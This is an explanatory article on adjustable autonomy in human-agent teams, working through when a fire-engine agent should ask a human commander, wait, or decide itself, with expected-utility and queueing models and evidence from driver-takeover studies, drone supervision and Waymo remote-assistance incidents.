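# Adjustable autonomy in human-agent teams when human input is late or wrong

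## What adjustable autonomy means

Adjustable autonomy is the ability of a software agent or robot to change, during a task, which decisions it makes itself and which it leaves to a person. Work under that name dates from at least the late 1990s, when researchers intended it for space missions and automated homes. The same questions have arisen again with personal assistants built on large language models. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) discusses when such an assistant should act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, and notes that these are established problems in adjustable autonomy.

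Several buildings in a city are on fire, and a software agent has to choose which fire its engine goes to. The agent has information about its own surroundings and whatever the other agents send it. The incident commander, the person in charge of the response, sees the whole city and might know, for instance, that the smaller of two fires is next to a hospital. The agent could ask the commander, but the fires spread to adjacent buildings in the meantime, and the commander may be busy with the other engines. *The Future of Disaster Response* (Schurr, Marecki et al., 2005) describes the prototype this example follows, DEFACTO, in which a human commander works with a team of simulated fire engines to save as many buildings as possible.

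In this literature, an agent is a program, or a robot controlled by one, that senses its surroundings and acts on what it senses to pursue a goal. A team is a group of agents, people, or both that works on a joint task, which here is containing the fires. An agent has autonomy over a decision when it can make that decision and act on it without waiting for anyone. It can have autonomy over some decisions and not others, so a fire engine might pick its own route but leave the choice of fire to the commander. A transfer of control gives authority over one decision to another person or agent, or takes it back. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) defines adjustable autonomy as an agent varying its own autonomy by transferring control of decisions to others, typically human users, in key situations.

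A rival definition makes autonomy a matter of degree. In the framework of Barber, Martin and McKay (2000), as Scerri and colleagues describe it, the members of a group divide votes among themselves, and an agent's autonomy over a decision is the influence its votes give it. For example, the commander might hold three votes on the choice of fire and the agent one. Most work on late or missing answers uses the simpler definition, in which one party holds the decision at any given moment.

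Either the agent or a person can adjust the agent's autonomy. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), a review, sorts transfers of control by who starts them and which way control moves. The engine's agent may hand the choice of fire to the commander because it cannot cope, or the commander may hand it to the agent. Either may also take the choice from the other, although the review notes that agents rarely do this, and only when the human operator is performing too poorly. A person can also adjust autonomy in advance by setting limits on what the agent may decide.

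Adjustments can also follow a fixed rule. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives one that compares the expected future cost of leaving control with the machine to that of giving it to the human. The rule is deliberately asymmetric. The human may take control without the machine's agreement, and the rule accounts for how likely that is, but control returns to the machine only by mutual agreement. In the fire example, this protects the commander's authority, but a commander who has stopped answering cannot agree to hand control back, so the engine would need a separate provision for silence.

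### Neighbouring ideas

Levels of automation are the oldest related idea. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a ten-level scale, from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the machine carries out the whole task without help. Sheridan and Verplank meant the levels to describe a designer's options, and Sheridan later remarked, with some concern, that people had taken them more seriously than expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split the work into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Under this model, a fire engine could be highly automated in finding fires and driving to them, while a person still chooses which fire to fight.

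If a designer fixes an engine's autonomy at a low level for that selection, the engine always asks the commander. This works when one building is burning and the commander is watching the screen, but badly when ten engines ask at once. An engine with autonomy fixed at a high level never asks, so it loses the benefit of the commander's view of the city. With adjustable autonomy, the same engine can ask when the commander is watching a single fire and choose alone when ten engines would otherwise ask at once.

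Some experimental evidence supports adjusting autonomy. In a study recounted by Scerri and colleagues, Goodrich, Olsen, Crandall and Palmer (2001) ran remotely operated robots under four control systems. In the first, the operator steered directly; in the next two, the operator gave waypoints or only regions of interest; in the last, the robots were fully autonomous. As the operator neglected the robots more, performance fell less under the more autonomous systems. Each system's level of autonomy was fixed, so the study gives a reason to vary the level with the operator's attention but did not test an agent that does so.

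In mixed-initiative interaction, a person and a program work something out together, and either can make the next move. Scerri and colleagues distinguish it from adjustable autonomy because it assumes that the person is continually available and that there is often little or no time pressure. These assumptions would fit a commander and a planning program deciding where to station fire engines next month, but not the commander in the burning city, whose agent must allow for getting no reply. The distinction reflects what researchers have assumed rather than a difference in principle, and a mixed-initiative system that planned for the person's absence would be hard to distinguish from adjustable autonomy.

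Shared control of a movement is easier to distinguish from adjustable autonomy. If a driver turns the steering wheel and software corrects the angle, both contribute to one motion at once. Research on remotely operated vehicles has long distinguished this kind of sharing from trading control, where one side hands over the task completely. A fire engine has to go to one fire or the other, so the commander and the agent can't blend their choices and have to trade the decision. The terms are still used loosely. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) treats adjustable autonomy as a feature that shared-autonomy systems frequently include, and also calls it "adaptive automation". It describes a common principle in such systems, that the human leads the team by setting objectives and making strategic decisions rather than constantly issuing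 low-level commands.

When a person must approve every action, that person keeps all the authority. The engine's agent would propose a fire to fight, then a route, then a place to park, and wait for the commander to agree to each before acting. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests burden people, and that referring a decision to someone is ineffective when they lack the time, context or expertise to judge it. Software agents with approval prompts have the same problem. In DEFACTO, the agents make nearly all the coordination decisions themselves and refer only key ones to a person. Schurr and colleagues give the example of accepting a role to rescue a civilian from a burning building, which the human who will go inside should decide.

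### The formal problem

Scerri and colleagues found no earlier formal definition of the general problem, least of all for teams, and wrote one. They define an instance of the problem as a tuple of six elements, ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩.

| Element | Symbol | In the fire case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A | The program acting for one fire engine |
| Joint activity | α | Containing the fires and saving as many buildings as possible |
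| Role | ρ | This engine's part, putting out one of the fires |
| Coordination constraints | ≍ | The engine must arrive before its fire spreads; two engines should not both take a fire that needs only one |
| Decision | d | Which fire to go to |
| Those able to decide | E | The agent and the commander |

The agent's primary goal is the success of the joint activity, and it performs its role to serve that goal. An agent whose only goal was to get the best possible answer to its own question would wait for the commander no matter how many buildings burned. E, the set of those able to decide, can include people outside the team, such as a building engineer on the telephone.

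The agent can take two kinds of action. It can transfer control of the decision to anyone in E, including itself, any number of times. It can also make a coordination change, which alters the team's arrangements, often to allow more time for the decision. For example, it might ask a neighbouring engine to hold the edge of the larger fire for a few minutes, which would take that engine away from its other work. When the agent transfers control, it has no guarantee of when an answer will come or how good it will be. It may not even be able to tell whether the person has noticed the request, for example when it was sent by email.

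The agent must choose the actions that give the team the highest expected utility. This formulation covers one decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit, because a person who is handed many decisions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. The limit is significant when one commander handles decisions from ten engines.

### Expected utility and the early rules for handing over

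Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going to the right fire saves ten buildings and going to the wrong one saves four. The agent picks the right fire six times in ten:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 buildings.

The commander, with the better view, picks it nine times in ten:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 buildings.

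These figures are the decision quality of the agent and the commander, which is the expected value of each one's decision before any loss from delay. That loss is called the wait cost, and the whole team bears it until someone decides. If the commander takes three minutes to answer and the team loses one building per minute, the expected value of asking is 9.4 − 3 = 6.4, and the agent does better to decide by itself.

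Early systems used simpler tests, and Scerri and colleagues pick out four. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) had the agent hand over a decision when the expected utility of doing so exceeded that of deciding alone. This is the same comparison as above, and its result depends on what the utilities include. Horvitz's calendar assistant, LookOut, could act, refrain from acting or open a dialogue with its user, depending mainly on how likely the user was to have the goal that the action would serve. It did not account for a user who failed to answer in time. When Scerri and colleagues put LookOut's choice into their own model and added a wait cost, the best option depended on how fast that cost grew. Leaving out the wait cost may do little damage when the user is sitting at a workstation, but in the fire engine example it accounts for the difference between 9.4 and 6.4.

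Gunderson and Martin (1999) considered only uncertainty and had the agent give up control whenever it was high. A fire engine's agent facing two equally dangerous fires would be very uncertain which to choose and would ask, although either choice would do about as well and asking takes time. Dorais and colleagues (1998) had the agent hand over control when its mistake could cause significant harm. Nearly every choice between fires meets that test, so the agent would nearly always ask, even when the delay would do more harm than the mistake. Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) had the agent hand over decisions it lacked the capability to make. The fire engine's agent can choose between fires, though less well than the commander, so it would never ask.

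Each test considers a relevant factor, but all share the weakness of a one-shot hand-over, in which the agent chooses once between deciding alone and asking a person, with no later transfer of control. If the agent asks and the commander never answers, the agent keeps waiting.

### Markov decision processes

To do better, an agent deciding whether to ask has to consider what it will do if no answer has come after one minute, or after two. Scerri and colleagues use a Markov decision process for this, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions in sequence when their results are uncertain. The model includes the states the world can be in and the actions available in each. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Rewards, which can be negative, attach a value to what happens on the way. A policy names an action for every state,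 and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything in the past that still matters, such as how many minutes have gone by, has to be part of the state.

The fire case is a small example with three undecided states, at minutes 0, 1 and 2, and a finished state. At minutes 0 and 1, the agent can choose a fire itself or leave the choice with the commander for another minute. At minute 2, it must choose. The commander has a 0.5 probability of answering in any given minute. A choice by the agent is worth 7.6 and a choice by the commander 9.4, as before. Waiting the first minute loses half a building, and waiting the second loses two, because the fire has reached the next roof.

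The way to solve it is to start at the end. At minute 2 the agent chooses, which is worth 7.6. At minute 1, waiting is worth

0.5 × 9.4 + 0.5 × 7.6 − 2 = 6.5,

which is less than the 7.6 from choosing at once, so at minute 1 the agent should choose. At minute 0, waiting is worth

0.5 × 9.4 + 0.5 × 7.6 − 0.5 = 8.0,

which is more than 7.6. The best policy is to ask the commander, wait one minute, and then take the decision back. No one-shot rule can produce that policy, and it is the simplest case of a planned series of transfers.

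Scerri and colleagues define a process with the same structure but more elements. Each state records who has control, whether that person or agent has responded, and the time. The possible actions are to transfer control to any person or agent able to make the decision, to wait, or to make a coordination change, which in the model sets the clock back and incurs a fixed penalty.

The policy works well only if its numbers are accurate. In the example, the commander's advantage over the agent is 1.8 buildings. The second minute of waiting loses two buildings, so it would not be worthwhile even if an answer were certain. The first minute loses 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer within that minute is above 0.5 ÷ 1.8, or about 28 per cent. If the commander answers only one request in five within the minute, the agent should not ask.

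## Why people answer late or wrongly

The fire example assumed that the commander has an even chance of answering in any given minute and makes the right choice nine times in ten. Both probabilities depend on what the commander is doing when the request arrives. A commander who is already looking at the two fires could answer in seconds. A commander on the radio to another engine has to notice the request, find the street on the map and work out what is burning there, and by then the map may be out of date.

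### The parts of a delay

Between a request and its answer, a person has to notice the request, regain an understanding of the situation, decide, and communicate the decision.

People can take longer to notice a request than to do everything else involved in answering it. A commander won't see an icon change colour on a map until they look at the map, but they can hear a sound while looking elsewhere.

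After turning to a new problem, a person needs time to understand it. Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is going on situation awareness, and they usually divide it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The commander may see both fires at a glance but need another half-minute to realise that the wind is carrying the smaller one towards a hospital. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) call this step "cognitive reorientation" in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising drones. They counted it together with the time spent deciding, because their software recorded when an operator turned to a drone and when the operator sent it a new instruction, but not when the operator understood the problem.

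Deciding takes longer when there is more to weigh, such as a second engine that could reach the same fire. Communicating includes both the physical act of answering and the link that carries the answer. The link is usually a small part of the wait. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs remote assistants who answer questions from the cars. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay on the connection at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on letters from seven driverless-car companies and gives average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at one company. Delays of that size would matter to someone steering a car remotely, but they matter much less to someone answering a question from a stationary car, who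 may need several seconds just to read it.

### Drivers taking back the wheel

Researchers have measured the response times of drivers in partly automated cars in great detail. In the usual experiment, the car drives itself, and the driver may read or watch a film. When the car approaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a takeover request. The time the driver then has to resume control before the car reaches that situation is called the time budget.

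*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. In one experiment near the low end, participants only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

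Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which separates the effect of one change from differences between studies. The table gives the average change in takeover time, and an asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
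| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s* |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s* |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s* |
| Some takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s* |

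The first row shows that drivers took longer to respond when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before touching the wheel. Response times from relaxed conditions are therefore a poor guide to how fast the same person could respond in an emergency. The phone result has a more physical explanation. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and understand the request.

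Average response times can hide the slow responses that cause accidents. If nine drivers respond in 2 seconds and a tenth takes 12, the mean is 3 seconds, but a car that allows 5 seconds will not give the tenth driver enough time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that takeover times are typically skewed in this way, with a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages also leave out participants who never responded. The averages therefore understate the problem for an agent that has to plan for getting no response.

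Nearly all the 129 studies used driving simulators, and only five used real cars. Most of the studies also tested the same participants under several conditions, and the table shows how much practice shortens the response. Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. They calculate an average response time of 1.14 seconds for those takeovers, less than half the figure from Zhang and colleagues. The drivers in the manufacturers' cars may have responded faster because the danger was real, or because they were professionals paid to watch the road.

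Zhang and colleagues suggest that the direction of an effect may carry over from a simulator even if its size in seconds does not. But the direction is itself uncertain for some factors. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers and urgent requests with slower ones. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both. The two syntheses agree that a longer time budget goes with a slower response and that a takeover request speeds it up.

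The drivers' response times are of little use for the fire commander, because a driver sits at the controls of one vehicle with one thing to respond to, while the commander may be out of the room. The more useful results are that practice and an audible signal shorten the response, and that people use the time they have.

### Losing track of the situation

Unlike a driver who receives an alarm, people who supervise several machines often have to notice for themselves that one of them needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured how long that took. Twelve participants each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack targets at set times. The drones flew themselves, and the participants changed their plans when events required it. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, a quieter one with 7 events that called for a new plan and a busier one with 13.

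The participants worked with one of four versions of the software. The first listed the schedule as a text table, and the second drew it as a timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods and advice on how to relieve them. The operator armed and fired the weapons in these three versions, but in the fourth the software did so unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Cummings and Mitchell divided the time that drones spent waiting into three kinds. On average, drones waited 81.5 seconds while the operator dealt with them, 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone, and 263.7 seconds because the operator had not realised that they needed attention. This last kind made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. If something similar holds for fire engines, most of the commander's delay comes before the commander starts thinking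 about the question.

Automating more of the work did not remove this kind of delay, as operators of the most automated version still overlooked drones that needed help. Situation awareness can decline under a heavy workload because tasks compete for attention, and under a light one because people become bored or complacent. A commander with less to do therefore may not notice the next request any sooner.

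The experiment was small, with three people using each version. The participants were students, officer cadets and serving military personnel with an average age of 26. Most had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones outside the laboratory. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so its times do not match those of a real mission. Cummings and Mitchell inferred a loss of awareness whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so an operator who was thinking about that drone would also have been counted as having lost awareness.

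### One person and many agents

Even an attentive commander can only answer one engine at a time. Robotics researchers have a simple estimate of how many machines one person can handle. It uses the neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used this as their measure of a robot's autonomy. The other quantity is the interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get the robot working acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich also proposed a metric called fan-out, which Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define as the number of robots that one person can operate at once. In its usual form, the estimate is

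fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If a fire engine can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of the commander's time, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. While the commander deals with one engine, the other nine are working.

This is only true if the engines take turns perfectly. Real requests sometimes arrive together, and then some have to wait. The standard model is a queue with a single server. Requests reach one commander at random moments, and the commander answers them in order of arrival. Reply times vary at random around an average of *s* minutes, with many short replies and a few long ones. The load, ρ, is the share of time the commander is busy.

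Suppose that a new request finds *L* requests ahead of it on average, counting the one that the commander is working on. It has to wait for all of those and then for its own reply, so the mean time to an answer is

T = s × (1 + L).

The average number of requests in the system also equals the rate at which they arrive, λ, multiplied by the time each one spends there, so L = λT. Since the load is ρ = λs, combining the two equations gives

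T = s ÷ (1 − ρ).

If the commander takes an average of one minute to handle each request, the mean time from request to answer is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 minutes at 50 per cent load, 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 minutes at 90 per cent and 20 minutes at 95 per cent. The commander handles each request as quickly as before, but at 90 per cent load, a new request has an average of nine others ahead of it.

In this model, the chance of an answer within the first minute is about 39 per cent if the commander is busy half the time and 10 per cent if the commander is busy 90 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, waiting that minute was worthwhile only if the chance was at least 28 per cent, so the engine should ask only a commander who is busy less than about two-thirds of the time. The real threshold may be lower, because the model assumes that a busy commander answers as quickly and as well as an idle one. Cummings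 and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

For a fixed team, the formula somewhat overstates the delay, because an engine that is already waiting sends no new requests. If ten engines each work alone for an average of nine minutes and then need an average of one minute of attention, with both times varying at random, the mean time to an answer is 3 minutes. The fan-out estimate allowed for only 1 minute. The commander is still idle about 17 per cent of the time, because the requests come in bunches with gaps between them.

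Cummings and Mitchell corrected the estimate by adding the waiting time to the interaction time:

corrected fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Including the waits from the busier session lowered the estimated number of drones one person could manage by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software version. The fall was 36 per cent for the version that fired by itself.

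The correction is awkward to use for planning because the waiting time depends on the size of the team. In the fire example, ten engines each wait 2 minutes on average for the commander, so the formula gives a limit of 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4. But in a team of four, each engine would wait only about 20 seconds, so that limit is too strict. The limit matches the team size at about six engines. Cummings and Mitchell always used four drones, and they offer the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many drones a person could control.

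*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, seems to contradict this. It reports that the largest team a person can manage is always equal to or greater than the fan-out. The fire example suggests how both results could be right. An eleventh engine would fill some of the commander's idle time and raise the average number of engines working without help from 7.5 to 7.9, but it would also raise the mean time to an answer from 3 minutes to 3.5. Getting more done in total while each member waits longer could be worthwhile for robots surveying an area, the task the study simulated, but not for engines that lose a building for every minute of delay.

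The order of the answers also matters. In the Carnegie Mellon simulations, the robots covered the area much faster when the operator used a scheduling rule other than first come, first served. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, warn that a supervisor who reaches a high-priority task too late can cause a catastrophe, and they propose software that directs the supervisor's attention. In the fire example, the commander should answer the engine whose fire is about to spread before one that asked earlier where to refill.

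#### When everyone asks at once

Adding people to answer requests helps when the requests are independent, because each one can go to whoever is free. According to Waymo, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Such a ratio can work if few cars need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area that day, and that a car that has requested confirmation waits until an assistant responds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions,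 but that the requests came in a spike and formed a backlog, and some of the late answers added to the congestion.

The Voice of San Francisco reported that the cars coped early in the blackout but that requests overloaded the system by evening. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That figure does not separate cars waiting for an answer from cars held up by other traffic.

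The single-server formula would have forecast that evening poorly, because it assumes that requests arrive independently, whereas here a single power cut caused them all. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some of the stalled cars were also blocking others, so clearing the jam might have meant moving particular cars first. At a city hearing described by SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, Waymo's representatives acknowledged that the surge in requests had also slowed answers on the telephone line for emergency crews.

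To reduce the number of confirmation requests after the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. An agent that expects an answer within a minute should consider whether every other agent is about to ask the same question.

### How answers go wrong

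NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus, and there was no crash.

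The NTSB has not established why the assistant gave the wrong answer. Several common kinds of error could have caused it, and the same kinds could misdirect a fire engine.

The assistant may have lacked local information, for instance if the camera pictures didn't show the lights clearly. A fire commander makes this kind of error by sending an engine down a street blocked by a fallen wall that only the crew on the spot can see. The agent can often prevent such errors by including what it knows in the request.

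People may also answer wrongly because information that was once correct is now out of date. The commander's map may still show a fire as small several minutes after it has reached the next roof. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant old images of the bus. That seems unlikely if the delay was the usual fraction of a second, because four other cars went past while the taxi waited for its answer.

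Overload makes people look less carefully. With nine other engines waiting, the commander may choose the bigger fire at a glance and miss the hospital beside the smaller one. Overload might also have led the assistant in Michigan to answer after a quick look, although the NTSB does not report how busy the assistant was.

People can also trust a machine too much and accept its advice without checking it properly, which is called automation bias. If the engine's agent marks one fire as its recommendation and is usually right, the commander may get into the habit of confirming whatever it marks. The human check then adds delay but no information. Cummings and Mitchell warn that the risk grows as automation is given more authority, and that in unfamiliar conditions the operator may not understand the situation well enough to tell whether the automation is working.

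Their experiment showed a related effect among operators whose software gave advice. The software could recommend moving a target's deadline to relieve a busy period. This advice was good for the conflict in question but not for the whole schedule, and following it sometimes created another conflict. Operators became fixated on resolving these predicted conflicts. In the busier session, their drones waited significantly longer in the queue than those of operators with the most automated version, and the operators spent more time unaware of problems. The advice drew their attention away from the drones, which is not quite the same as accepting wrong answers. The group that received advice had three people.

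A slip is an error in carrying out a correct intention. The commander decides on the smaller fire but taps the larger one, or the assistant sees the flashing lights but presses the wrong button. Asking the person to confirm can catch a slip, but it doesn't help a commander who cannot see the fallen wall, and it adds work for one who is already overloaded.

Waymo describes its assistants' replies as advice that the car can use or reject. The senator's office cites the bus incident as a reason to doubt that the car will reject wrong replies, since it followed one that was wrong about something in front of its own cameras.

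### Speed against accuracy

Pressing people to answer faster can reduce delay, but it may make their answers worse. Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found fast but hazardous takeovers, with hard braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload. In the synthesis of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were likewise associated with harsher manoeuvres, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes.

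Some of that association arises because a car about to hit something needs a fast response and a hard turn of the wheel, however well the driver decides, and not because haste causes mistakes. Experiments that give drivers different time budgets provide better evidence. Liang and colleagues describe one by Gold and colleagues (2013), in which drivers with 5 seconds took over after 2.1 seconds on average and drivers with 7 seconds took over after 2.9. The experiment led to a recommended budget of at least 7 seconds, even though both groups had, on average, begun to act well within the time they had.

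A driver taking over from automation starts to turn the wheel before having the car properly under control. Liang and colleagues took ten studies that recommended a time budget for takeover and subtracted each study's measured takeover time from its recommended budget. Takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds, and the remainder averaged 6 seconds. If those recommendations are sound, drivers need more than twice as long to finish taking over safely as to start. Similarly, a commander's first reply over the radio may only show that the commander has begun to think about the question.

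Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the time budget rises above what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who receives a request very early may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues describe the pattern only qualitatively and do not say where the decline begins.

For a commander, an answer can also become obsolete while it is on its way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a commander who thinks for one minute would choose the right fire 80 per cent of the time, and that this rises to 90 per cent after three minutes and 92 per cent after six. In each minute there is also a 5 per cent chance that the fires change enough to make the choice wrong. The chance that the answer is still right when it arrives is then

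after one minute: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

after three minutes: 0.90 × 0.95³ = 0.77

after six minutes: 0.92 × 0.95⁶ = 0.68.

A commander who thinks for three minutes is barely more likely to be right than one who thinks for one minute, and a commander who thinks for six is less likely to be right than either. These figures leave out the buildings that burn in the meantime and apply only if the commander starts thinking at once. If the request first waits five minutes in a queue, and the commander then answers from the picture that came with it, even a one-minute decision has only a 0.80 × 0.95⁶ = 0.59 chance of being right, slightly below the engine's own 0.6.

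## How long an agent should wait for an answer

In the first fire example, the best plan was for the engine's agent to ask the commander, wait one minute and then choose for itself. Scerri and colleagues call this kind of plan a transfer-of-control strategy. The agent sets out a sequence of transfers of control and coordination changes in advance, then follows it until whoever has control makes the decision. If the commander answers within the minute, the agent skips the remaining steps.

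Planning what to do after asking can change whether an agent should ask at all. For example, a commander with excellent judgement who is often away from the desk is a poor choice if the agent can only ask once and wait, but may be a good choice if it can take the decision back before the fire spreads.

### What the agent needs to know

Scerri and colleagues compare strategies using four quantities, which their experience with an office system suggested were the critical ones for many kinds of joint work.

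Decision quality (Q) is lower for someone who makes more mistakes, and lower still if those mistakes have serious consequences. It can also change while the agent waits.

The response time distribution gives the probability that a person will have answered by each moment after the request. The equations below describe it with two functions. p(t) is the probability per minute, calculated at the time of the request, that the answer arrives at minute t, and S(t) is the probability that no answer has arrived by minute t.

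The wait cost, W(t), is what the team has lost by minute t if nobody has decided. Scerri and colleagues assume that it never falls and that it stops growing at some deadline, when the delay has done all the damage it can. For a fire engine, the deadline might be when the building has burned down.

A coordination change causes some loss itself but gives the agent a certain amount of extra time to wait for an answer. If a neighbouring engine holds the edge of the fire for eight minutes, losses from delay then grow as slowly as they did eight minutes earlier, but the losses so far remain.

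### How to write a strategy

Scerri and colleagues write a strategy as a string of letters. The letter A means the agent decides, H means the human has control, and D means the agent makes a coordination change. A number in brackets limits how long someone keeps control.

| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A | Decides at once |
| H | Asks the human and waits without limit |
| H(5)A | Asks the human, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
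| HDHA | Asks, makes a coordination change if no answer comes, leaves the decision with the human for longer, then decides |

The one-shot rules in earlier systems allowed only A or H. The notation allows any strategy that begins with a transfer of control, and further transfers and coordination changes can follow in any order. A strategy can also end with the human, as in ADAH. The agent first tries to decide by itself. If it is too busy with more urgent work, it changes the coordination to gain time, tries again and finally hands the decision to the human.

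The number of possible strategies grows quickly. If 25 people and agents can make a decision, there are more than 150 billion ways to pass it along in eight steps, even before choosing how long each one keeps it. When a strategy omits these times, as HDHA does, Scerri and colleagues assume the agent uses the best times.

### The expected utility of a strategy

A decision made at minute t is worth its quality minus the wait cost so far, or Q − W(t). A strategy's expected utility, EU, is the average of this value over all the times the decision might be made. The equations below follow Scerri and colleagues but treat decision quality as constant to keep them short. Q(H) is the quality of the human's decision, and Q(A) is the quality of the agent's. The agent can decide instantly.

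If the agent decides alone,

EU(A) = Q(A) − W(0).

If it asks and waits without limit,

EU(H) = ∫ p(t) [Q(H) − W(t)] dt, over all t from 0 onwards.

The expected value of waiting until the human answers is the quality of the human's decision minus the average wait cost. This assumes that an answer eventually comes. If the human might never answer, the agent also has to include that case, with the full wait cost and no decision to offset it.

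If the agent asks with a time-out at minute T,

EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q(H) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q(A) − W(T)].

The integral covers answers that arrive before the time-out. The other term covers the case in which no answer has arrived by then and the agent decides at minute T.

A coordination change alters the wait cost from the moment the agent makes it. If the agent makes the change at minute k, buying b minutes at price c, the cost of a decision at a later minute t is

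C(t) = W(k) + [W(t − b) − W(k − b)] + c.

W(k) is the loss up to the change, the part in square brackets is the growth since then on the clock that the agent has set back, and c is the price. Scerri and colleagues print this cost in two places with different signs, and the signs here are those of their full strategy equations. The expected utility of the whole strategy is then

EU(HDHA) = ∫₀ᵏ p(t) [Q(H) − W(t)] dt + ∫ₖᵀ p(t) [Q(H) − C(t)] dt + S(T) [Q(A) − C(T)].

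Suppose a fire spreads at an increasing rate, so that the wait cost is 0.05t² buildings after t minutes. At minute 8, when the team has lost 3.2 buildings, the agent makes a change that sets the rate of spread back eight minutes but adds a loss equal to one building. If the commander answers at minute 10, the total loss is 3.2 + 0.2 + 1 = 4.4, compared with 5 without the change. If the answer comes at minute 9, the total is 4.25, compared with 4.05 without the change, so the change leaves the team worse off.

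### When to stop waiting

To find the best time-out, consider an agent that has waited T minutes without an answer and could wait slightly longer. The relevant chance is that of an answer in the next moment, given that none has come so far. Statisticians call this the hazard rate, and it equals

r(T) = p(T) ÷ S(T).

If the answer comes, the team gets the human's decision instead of the agent's and gains Q(H) − Q(A). The further delay costs W′(T) per minute, where W′ is the rate at which the wait cost is growing. The agent should therefore keep waiting while

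r(T) × [Q(H) − Q(A)] > W′(T).

Differentiating EU(HA) gives the same result. The slope is S(T) × {r(T) [Q(H) − Q(A)] − W′(T)}, so a later time-out raises the expected utility as long as the inequality holds.

In the first fire example, waiting a minute was worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 buildings, which is more than the loss from the first minute of delay but less than the loss from the second.

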